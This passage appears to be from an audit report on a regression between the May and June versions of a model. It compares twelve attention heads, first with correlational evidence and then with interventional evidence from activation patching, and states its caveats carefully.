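The auditor compared the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads in the May and June versions, using activations that the developer supplied. In twelve heads, the outputs changed more on leaflet questions that the June version answered wrongly than on those it answered correctly. The difference passed a threshold that the auditor had set beforehand and corrected for 1,024 comparisons, and it appeared again on 300 new questions. The twelve heads are candidates for further testing, but this evidence does not establish that they caused the wrong answers, that their weights are faulty or that retraining them would help. The auditor also could not confirm that the activations came from the deployed service.

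**A finding from interventional evidence**

On 1,000 new questions, copying the May outputs of the twelve heads into the June version recovered 70% of the lost accuracy (95% interval: 53% to 87%). None of 99 random groups of twelve heads from the same layers recovered more than 8%. Restoring the twelve heads' outputs is therefore enough to undo most of the damage on these questions. Restoring their May weights under the June software recovered only 1% (95% interval: −6% to 8%), so the auditor rejects the claim that these weights are the main source of the fault. The auditor used a copy whose weights and settings matched signed records from every public server on 3 July. The finding applies to this type of question and that configuration. The auditor has not tested the retrained version.
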